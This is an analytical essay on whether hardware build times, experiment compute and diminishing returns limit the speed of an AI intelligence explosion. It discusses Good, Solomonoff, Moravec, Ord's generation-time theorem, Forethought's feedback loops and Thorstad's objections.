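# Physical limits on the speed of an intelligence explosion: designing hardware and building it

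## Design time and build time

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Writers on the subject mostly ask how good AI systems could become at research, but the speed of an explosion could also depend on how long hardware takes to build. Even if a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) could design a better computer in an hour without making mistakes, somebody would still need to make the chips, and perhaps first build the factory, the machines inside it and the power plant that supplies it. This might take months or many years, depending on how much of that already existed.

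The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

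Every step of that argument is about design. Good opens the paper by urging the "early construction" of the first such machine, but his step from one machine to the next leaves out construction. To get from better designs to better machines, the argument needs a further premise, either that building a machine takes little time compared with designing it or that building speeds up too. If neither is true, an explosion can still happen, but only as fast as the machines can be manufactured.

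Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it nonsense that an AI will start producing ever better AIs by itself. He argues in elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* that a system cannot keep improving unless it can also improve its training, add to its hardware and pass demanding tests in the real world. This may be a reason to doubt the explosion or only to expect a slower one, depending on how long the hardware and the tests take.

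Design time is the time spent thinking, calculating, simulating and finding errors before and between physical builds. Build time is the time it takes to make, assemble, install and physically test the hardware once the design exists.

Debugging takes both design time and build time. If a circuit adds two numbers wrongly, a simulation can expose the error before anyone makes the chip, and a faster thinker will find it sooner. But if the finished chip overheats in one corner because the raw material contains an impurity nobody has measured, calculations from the drawings can't reveal the problem, since the drawings don't show the impurity. Somebody has to make the chip and test it. Fixing the problem then takes more design time to work out the cause and more build time to make the corrected chip.

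The opening question's "make no mistakes" is therefore a much stronger assumption than its one hour, because it requires the designer to already have every relevant fact about the materials and the machines. A real superintelligence could partly meet that requirement. With better physical models, it could use calculation to find some faults that engineers now discover only in a prototype, and it could plan each test to expose several faults at once. Each build it avoided would save a whole build time.

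### A worked example

A hypothetical computer takes 18 months to design and 6 months to build, for a total of 24 months. If an AI system designs it ten times faster, design takes 1.8 months and the whole cycle takes 7.8 months, which is a little more than three times faster. If design is instant, the cycle still takes 6 months, only 1.8 months less. Faster design alone therefore can't make the cycle more than four times faster, however intelligent the designer is.

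This arithmetic is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. When one part of a job gets faster, the unchanged part limits how much faster the whole job can get. If design takes up a fraction *p* of the original cycle and becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is three quarters, so the speedup of the whole cycle approaches its limit of four as *s* grows.

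The analogy is limited because build time can also be shortened. Halving the build time in the original 24-month cycle saves 3 months, an eighth of the total. Once design is instant, halving the build time doubles the speed of the cycle. An AI developer whose systems can design hardware very quickly would therefore have a strong reason to use them to speed up building too.

Mistakes also change the calculation. If one fault shows up only in the finished machine, the makers must build it twice. Not counting the time needed to think of a repair, the original cycle then takes 30 months, with 18 for design and 6 for each build. Instant design cuts this to 12 months, a speed-up of two and a half times. If the instant designer also avoids the faulty build, the cycle takes 6 months, a speed-up of five times. Avoiding that build saves 6 months at either pace of design, which is a fifth of the original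 cycle but half of the cycle with instant design.

The example also keeps the two stages strictly in sequence, whereas a real firm can design its next product while it builds the current one. With instant design and a large enough factory, a new and better computer might come off the line every day. But each computer's design would be six months old and could use nothing learned from machines that were still unfinished when it was designed. Overlap increases the number of new designs that reach production without shortening the wait for any one of them, or for what can be learned only from a finished machine.

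### Three feedback loops

How much has to be built depends on what the AI system sets out to improve. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and the techniques applied to a model after its main training. In the chip technology loop, they take over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The same number of factories can then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots make more chips by building and running more factories, and they also mine and transport the raw materials.

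| Loop | Main lag today | Rough room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new leading model | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months, to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

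An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The estimates of room measure effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it.

Training a model falls between design time and build time. It requires no new hardware to be made, but the run takes months because the chips need that long to do the arithmetic, and thinking harder in the meantime does not shorten it. More intelligence helps only if it reduces the arithmetic or finds improvements that need no new training run. There are many improvements of the second kind, and Forethought estimates that developers could make and test some of them within a day.

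Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect automation to arrive in the order shown in the table. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can produce training data by recording their own staff at work. Chip research is harder to learn from outside because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not develop AI. Its tasks are also more varied, and its experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production needs advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been slow. Even if AI systems took over software and chip research on the same day, the software loop could go round several times before the first improved chips were ready. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one full turn the generation time. It differs from loop to loop, as do the companies and countries in control.

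The estimates of room for improvement are less reliable than those of the lags. For software, the three authors suppose that training the first AI system to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations. They estimate that a human's learning takes about 10^24, so software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learns as efficiently as a brain. The other seven orders are their guess at how far software could surpass the brain, which they consider very uncertain (their own summary gives the total as 13). The chip estimate is better grounded because it is based on Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, though they expect only about two of the six orders from the present kind of chip. Chip production could grow by a further nine orders if solar collectors in space captured all the energy that the sun emits.

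A loop may not keep accelerating even if there is room to improve. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, the three authors very roughly put the chance that progress accelerates at 50 per cent for the software loop alone, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. By these estimates, the software loop has the shortest lag but is the least likely to sustain itself, while the chip production loop is the most likely to do so but requires factories that take years to build.

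The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore depends largely on whether software gains can shorten the other lags. Forethought describes a scenario in which a software explosion ends after about three orders of magnitude of progress, and the hardware feedback loops that follow start slowly. In a faster scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI systems improve technology so much that chip-making and factory-building speed up before the software gains end. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find both plausible. They expect the parts with short lags to come first and then shorten the longer lags, but they do not measure how many months a given gain in intelligence would save in building a factory, which makes it hard to choose between the two scenarios.

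### AI research at the end of 2026

AI already does some of the work in the software loop. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Inc. Russia, citing a letter from AISI to the Prime Minister, reported that Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks at its developer, Anthropic, in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

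METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much this help speeds Anthropic up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved on a benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure is sensitive to method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

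The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, which is more than one every three months. Training runs can overlap, so these dates do not show how long any single run took. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power would hold up progress in the next twelve months, but was not confident of this, and the institute's letter lists scarce computing power among the things that could slow progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could soon do so, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

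### Three kinds of delay

A phrase like "years to build a factory" covers several kinds of waiting, and intelligence acts on them differently.

Some of the wait is for physical processes to finish. Concrete has to set, a silicon wafer goes through one treatment after another, and an experiment takes as long as the reaction it studies. Extra staff or computing power will not speed up these processes, though a cleverer engineer may find a different one that does the same job in less time. Each process has a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence could reduce, and today's duration may be far above it. Forethought offers the fruit fly as a reason to think so. A fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and lays up to a hundred eggs a day, so a well-fed population, brains included, can double in roughly a day. This shows that matter can assemble itself within days into something that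 computes. As Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge, it is much weaker evidence about chips, because a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs.

Other waits come from queues and permits. A finished design may sit for months until a factory has a free slot, or a building site may lie idle until an authority approves it. No physical process is under way during these waits, so their physical minimum is close to zero. Money, priority or a change in the rules can shorten them, but a better design may not. People can also lengthen such waits on purpose. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic now holds each new frontier model back for 14 days before using it to improve later ones, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Added to a training lag of three months, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 15 per cent, and 90 days would double it.

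The remaining kind is waiting for parts that have not been made yet. The standard example is ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. When ASML's researchers improve the machine, the company has to build the new version and install it in a factory before it can print any chips. By contrast, a new chip design that suits the machines already installed can often go into production without delay. ASML's machines also depend on the machines that make their components, which in turn depend on the machines that make them. Each step in this chain adds its own physical processes and queues, and a shortage at any step delays all the later ones.

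When machines are scarce, a rich buyer can pay to move up the queue, but this pushes every other buyer back and does not relieve the shortage, because the number of machines in the world stays the same. Paying to go first may be enough for one company that wants one factory, but an economy trying to double its factories needs more machines, and therefore more of whatever makes them.

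## Computers that design faster computers

An intelligence explosion could come from hardware improvements alone if computers did the research that makes computers faster. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on automating inductive reasoning, put this idea into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He expected machines of roughly human ability to join the world's computer scientists and eventually outnumber them.

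Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the argument in its simplest form. Researchers that are themselves programs take two years to double the speed of computers. They then move onto the faster computers, think twice as fast, and finish the next doubling in one year. The doublings after that take six months, then three months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four years, because each doubling takes half of the time remaining. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and computing speed grows without limit as the end of the fourth year approaches, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

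Solomonoff's own version is about money as well as time. He wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community as 1. He wrote *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* for the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation describes how spending adds researchers, and the second how researchers raise computing power per dollar, at a percentage rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, which means a community twice as large would double it every two. As computers get cheaper, spending adds researchers faster, and the added researchers make computers cheaper still. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole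 human community has, and *c* reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. He claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper at a steady rate, which until then had taken radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. His first equation also leaves out the time a factory needs to make the chips, so money becomes working researchers as soon as it is spent.

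### How little speed-up the model needs

The argument does not require speed to double in every generation. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest assumption that would suffice. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. This gives Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, if people do the research at a steady pace, and a singularity if computers do it.

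Moravec then called his assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. So he weakened the assumed link between knowledge and computing power. His model still produced a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew in proportion to knowledge. He got the square by assuming that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. The second assumption is about production, since someone has to build the extra computers.

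Counting generations makes it easier to see why the square is enough. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the *n*th works *n* times as fast. The generations then last 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … years. Ten of them take about 6 years, a thousand take about 15, and the total grows without limit. If the *n*th generation instead works *n*² times as fast, they last 2, ½, 2/9, ⅛ … years, and infinitely many of them take only about 3.3 years in total.

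*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) shows more precisely which growth rates lead to a singularity. If a quantity *x* grows at a rate equal to *x* itself, its growth is exponential and it never reaches infinity. If the rate is *x* raised to any power above 1, *x* reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 10 for the power 1.1 and 100 for the power 1.01. A rate of *x*(1 + log *x*) falls between these cases and gives doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, but no singularity. Squaring the log factor produces a singularity again. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", favoured doubly exponential growth because he could not see how a finite world could process infinite information.

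These results make a singularity look easy to reach if research speeds up with computing power. But in a message that Robin Hanson (1999) quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney argued that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating ever more computers wastes effort. The equations also leave out the time it takes to build a computer.

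### Adding build time

The following figures are illustrative and come from none of these authors. Suppose the first two years consist of 18 months of design and 6 months of building. Design time halves with each generation because the researchers think twice as fast, but build time stays at six months.

The second generation now takes 15 months instead of 12, and the third takes 10½ instead of 6. By the tenth, the researchers finish the design in about a day and then wait six months for the machine. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in speed, take about 8 years instead of 4. Growth then settles at one doubling every six months, or fourfold a year. This is very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, so the speed never becomes infinite.

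If build time falls by 10 per cent in each generation, from 6 months to 5.4, then 4.86 and so on, the build times total 60 months and the design times 36, so the series again ends, at 8 years. Whether the model contains a singularity therefore depends on whether build time has a floor, a minimum that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

| Build time in each generation | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 20 doublings | Date of the singularity |
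|---|---|---|---|
| None (the whole two years halve) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 years |
| Always 6 months | 8.0 | 13.0 | None |
| Falls 10% each time | 6.3 | 7.4 | 8 years |
| Falls 10% each time, to a floor of 1 month | 6.3 | 7.4 | None |
| Falls 1% each time | 7.8 | 12.1 | 53 years |
| 6 months divided by the generation's number | 4.5 | 4.8 | None |

Whether there is a singularity (the last column) is a poor guide to how quickly computers get faster. If build time falls by 1 per cent a generation, there is a singularity, but the developer reaches 20 doublings only slightly sooner than one whose build time never falls. If build time is six months divided by the generation's number (6 months, 3, 2, 1½ …), there is no singularity, yet computers become a million times faster in under five years.

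Twenty doublings may also be about the most that is possible. Forethought roughly estimated that chip technology could improve by six orders of magnitude, or about 20 doublings. The estimate is for effective compute, so it doesn't apply exactly to the speed of a single machine, but it suggests that improvements would run out after a finite number of doublings.

Design time falls automatically, because the designers run on the computers they improve. There is no reason in the arithmetic for build time to fall too. That would happen only if the designers also found a faster way to make hardware and then made the equipment for it.

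### Generations in place of a smooth curve

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, deals with this problem in general. Recent models of AI improving AI mostly use a differential equation borrowed from economics,

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *A* is some measure of AI capability. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially. Any *r* above 1 produces a singularity. In an equation like this, every tiny gain in *A* raises the speed of research at the very moment it occurs. There is no interval between thinking of an improvement and having a better researcher, and so no place in the equation for the length of the feedback loop.

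Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone held too near its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but one cycle of an AI feedback loop can take months or years, which is long enough for the steps to matter.

The version with steps is a difference equation, *A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ), in which each generation adds an amount that depends on the capability already reached. With *f*(*A*) = *A*², which gives a singularity when growth is continuous, the generations starting from 1 are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is doubly exponential, but capability stays finite after any number of generations. The same is true for every choice of *f*, because a finite number of finite additions has a finite sum.

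The list gives the order of the generations but not their dates, so Ord adds a second list, the generation times *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ …, where *T*ₙ is the time taken by the *n*th turn of the loop. He calls the combination a time-embedded difference equation. It lets a modeller change the size of an improvement and the time it takes independently, whereas smooth equations combine the two.

Ord's singularity theorem states when such a system reaches infinity at a finite date. It does so if and only if it meets two conditions:

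- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it lets infinitely many steps finish in a finite time.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the generations go on. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount of capability. If capability never passes some level, even infinitely many generations will not make it infinite. So a finite total time and unbounded capability are both necessary. Together they are also sufficient, because all the generations then finish by a finite date, and by that date capability has passed every finite level.

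Far exceeding one condition does not make up for narrowly missing the other. Ord gives the example of a system whose generation times shrink as 1/*n* while each generation multiplies capability by 2^*A*, which is far faster than any exponential growth. It has no singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ … has no finite total. Another system adds only 1/*n* to its capability in the *n*th generation, but its generation times shrink as 1/*n*^1.01. Those times have a finite total, and the system reaches infinity within it.

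The Zeno condition fails if generations have any minimum duration above zero, because infinitely many of them can't then fit into a finite time. If each generation takes at least a week, for example, a thousand generations take at least a thousand weeks.

Overlap between generations does not make a singularity possible. Ord gets the same result from an equation without separate generations, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*(*t* − *T*)), in which the rate of progress depends on the capability that existed a time *T* earlier. During any period of length *T*, progress depends only on levels that AI systems had reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so the gain during the period is finite too.

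### Generation time and doubling time

In the calculation with design and build time, each generation doubles computing speed, so generation time equals doubling time. The two differ when each generation improves capability by another factor. A loop that doubles capability every one-second generation has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two-second generation.

A falling doubling time therefore doesn't prove that the loop is getting shorter. Suppose every generation takes six months but the improvements grow, so that the first generation brings one doubling, the second brings two, and the next three bring 4, 8 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to about eleven days. After two and a half years there have been 31 doublings, a gain of about two billion times. Yet researchers still wait six months for each new machine, and there is no singularity. Doubling time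 can fall all the way to zero like this while generation time stays the same. This is why Ord regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal outcome of a strong feedback loop. In the smooth equations, such growth was an unusual case that required a very particular formula.

Ord expects real generation times to have a lower limit. The slowest loop he lists, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, takes decades. Developing better training methods takes months, and the fastest loop, redesigning a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), takes seconds. He thinks the fast loops do not remove the limit, because each changes only a small part of the system. An AI that kept rewriting its own scaffold would soon use up the available gains unless somebody also improved the model inside it. The theorem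 is mathematically proven, but the existence of a lower limit is Ord's judgement about engineering. That judgement is very plausible for any loop that includes making a physical object, but it does not settle whether the limit is a year or an hour.

If there is a floor, and each generation improves capability by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
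2. AI systems take over more and more of the work and generation time falls, so growth speeds up and is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches its own ceiling and levels off.

The equations with singularities may describe the second phase well, for example while each loop takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They fail when generation time stops falling. Build time reaches the table's one-month floor in the eighteenth generation, after about seven and a quarter years. If the improvements last that long, speed then doubles every month, or grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

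This also makes a floor less reassuring, since a floor rules out infinite growth but not very dangerous growth. Ord's example requires only a single jump in speed. If AI systems made research ten times faster and nothing else about its course changed, the world would get ten years of progress in every year. Laws, safety research and public understanding would have a tenth of the time to adapt to each new level of capability. For those who have to respond, the height of the floor matters much more than whether growth would become infinite without one.

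Measurements of progress will not settle whether growth ends in a singularity. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential but always finite, although the older equations would suggest a singularity. Both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the series, so a few terms can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require AI developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

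An infinite value can also be much less impressive than it sounds. If engineers measure an AI system by the average time between its mistakes, the measure becomes infinite as soon as the system's accuracy on the test tasks reaches 100 per cent.

### Objections to the growth assumptions

The models so far assume that each generation is better than the last. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks their defenders have not justified this assumption. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at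 18 months.

Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extended the accelerating trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord would also reject a prediction of infinite growth, and his fourth phase is a similar levelling-off. He and Thorstad disagree about how far growth might go before then.

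Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because the industry put vastly more labour and capital into research. He uses the same figure against Bostrom, who had treated the historical growth of computing as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI will not remove it.

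The usual reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but progress also depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows. In the economic models that Ord summarises, research becomes harder at a rate β, while extra researchers add to progress at a rate λ, which is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows. But if the researchers are programs, making them more efficient lets the same chips run more of them. The growth equation is then d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(1 + λ − β), and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β.

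A rough calculation from Thorstad's own figure suggests that harder ideas alone would hardly delay Solomonoff's singularity (again, the arithmetic is illustrative). The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, which is about 21 doublings at one every two years, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the one before. In the series 2, 1, ½ …, the researchers double their speed each time, so the second doubling takes 1.14 years instead of 1, and the whole series ends after about 4.7 years instead of 4. This assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, but the semiconductor industry's progress also required laboratories, equipment and factories, which faster thinking does not supply.

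Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This reply works better for the games than for weather prediction. Thorstad's objection matters less for Solomonoff's model, because a computer twice as fast runs the same researcher twice as fast, whether or not the researcher becomes cleverer. Ord therefore calls such a process an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. The objection is stronger against the assumption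 that cheap, fast researchers will soon become vastly more intelligent.

The evidence for an explosion is also thin. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately better design. He gave the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over an average person let him design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. By Ord's reasoning about finite stretches of data, the falling productivity of chip research also cannot prove that an explosion will fail.

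Physical obstacles remain, because better hardware needs mines, factories, specialised equipment and a great deal of energy. Thorstad accepts that intelligence might speed these up, but finds it implausible that all of them would become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He adds that chips already risk overheating, that new factories cost billions of dollars, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

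This objection does the most damage to Solomonoff's model, because a single step with a fixed duration is enough to remove the singularity. Thorstad's argument supports a slower intelligence explosion, though he concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt it. In his own illustration, developers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm, which by Amdahl's law still allows up to a tenfold gain. Ord's decade of progress in a year requires only a tenfold speed-up of AI research.

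## Better software on chips that already exist

Thorstad's physical obstacles apply to better computers, which somebody has to build before they can do any research. Better software can run on chips that are already installed. If AI systems find an algorithm that does the same work with half the arithmetic, those chips can do twice as much as soon as the developer switches to it. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an explosion that comes only from such improvements, with a fixed stock of chips. This is the main way around the limit that build time puts on the speed of an explosion.

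Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that developers then add no more chips. In practice developers would keep adding chips, so if an explosion is possible with a fixed number of them, it should also be possible with a growing number.

### One turn of the loop

The AI systems start with ideas, such as a new network design, cleaner training data or a better scaffold. They write the code and try most of the ideas in small experiments. They then repeat the successful experiments at a larger scale, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. The developer uses the changes that still help to train a new model, tests it and installs it on the same chips. More copies can work at once if the new model needs less compute to run, and each copy does better research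 if the model is more capable.

Thinking gets faster with every turn, but the experiments and the training run still occupy chips for hours, weeks or months. Experiments take up most of that chip time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into runs that did not directly produce a public model.

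The loop would start at a fast pace. Eth and Davidson estimate that human researchers already double the efficiency of AI software about every six months. Their estimate is a compromise between two figures for language models. Training efficiency doubles about every eight months, not counting some later improvements. The cost of running a model of a given quality halves every 3.6 months, but part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

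The workforce would also grow abruptly, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. In 2025, the chips that trained a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson guess that with that many researchers, the doubling time might fall from six months to one or two.

### The returns condition

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one program writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two programs. The next doubling needs more papers because the easiest ideas have already been used.

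| Doubling | Programs at work | Papers needed if the need triples | Months | Papers needed if the need grows by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, it outgrows the workforce and progress keeps slowing. If the number grows by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If the number exactly doubles, each doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

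More generally, the outcome depends on the returns to software research, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress explodes if returns are above 1 (the returns condition) and fizzles if they are below 1. In the toy model, returns are about 1.7 in the explosive case and 0.6 in the other.

Most of this literature uses *r* for the returns, but Ord used it for a different quantity, the exponent in d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*. Both have their tipping point at 1, the only value at which they are equal. If researchers do not duplicate one another's work, the exponent is 2 − 1/(returns), so returns of 2 correspond to an exponent of 1.5. A reader who compares an estimate from one paper with a threshold from another can easily mix them up.

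Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle, where each doubling of its efficiency takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson start from AI systems that can already do all AI research. They calculate that with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes software about 30 times more efficient in ten months. With returns of 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

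Researchers estimate the returns by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in the number of people working on it. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch AI's estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the data needed for reinforcement learning (1.6) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5), but consider these less relevant. They then adjust upwards, perhaps doubling the returns to account for improvements made after the main training and doubling them again for capability gains that efficiency figures miss. This gives returns of about 1 to 4.

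Those figures all come from years when researchers' supply of chips was growing. For a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a later analysis by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes a month, returns of 0.4 bring only an eightfold gain in the first year, whereas returns of 3.6 in theory bring unlimited progress within eleven weeks. The central value is above the threshold for an explosion, but the range is too wide to predict confidently whether one would happen.

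The toy model also treats a better AI system as the same researcher running on less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability. In its model, research consists of many tasks that cannot fully replace one another. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability shrinks the share that only people can do. The difference matters until research is fully automated, because the human share limits the speed-up however many copies of the AI are running (Amdahl's law).

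### When experiments run short

Research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a growing number of AI researchers may end up waiting for the same machines. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson counts this among the strongest objections to a software explosion.

Its force depends on how well thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a laboratory gets equal benefit from researchers and chips, then adds researchers but no chips. The table gives illustrative figures for how many times faster its research would go at three values of the elasticity.

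| Researchers multiplied by | Elasticity 2 (substitutes) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

In the first column, researchers can avoid most experiments by reasoning, so the fixed supply of chips hardly matters. In the middle column, the speedup has no limit, but going ten times as fast takes a hundred times as many researchers. The last column follows Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half experiments, so the speedup never exceeds a factor of two.

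That middle case can be enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of the returns in three branches of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. But those are returns to all research inputs together. According to a forum's automatic summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributing two-thirds of research output to compute cuts the returns to roughly a third, which is below 1. The returns fall because an AI workforce multiplies only labour, which accounts for the remaining third of output.

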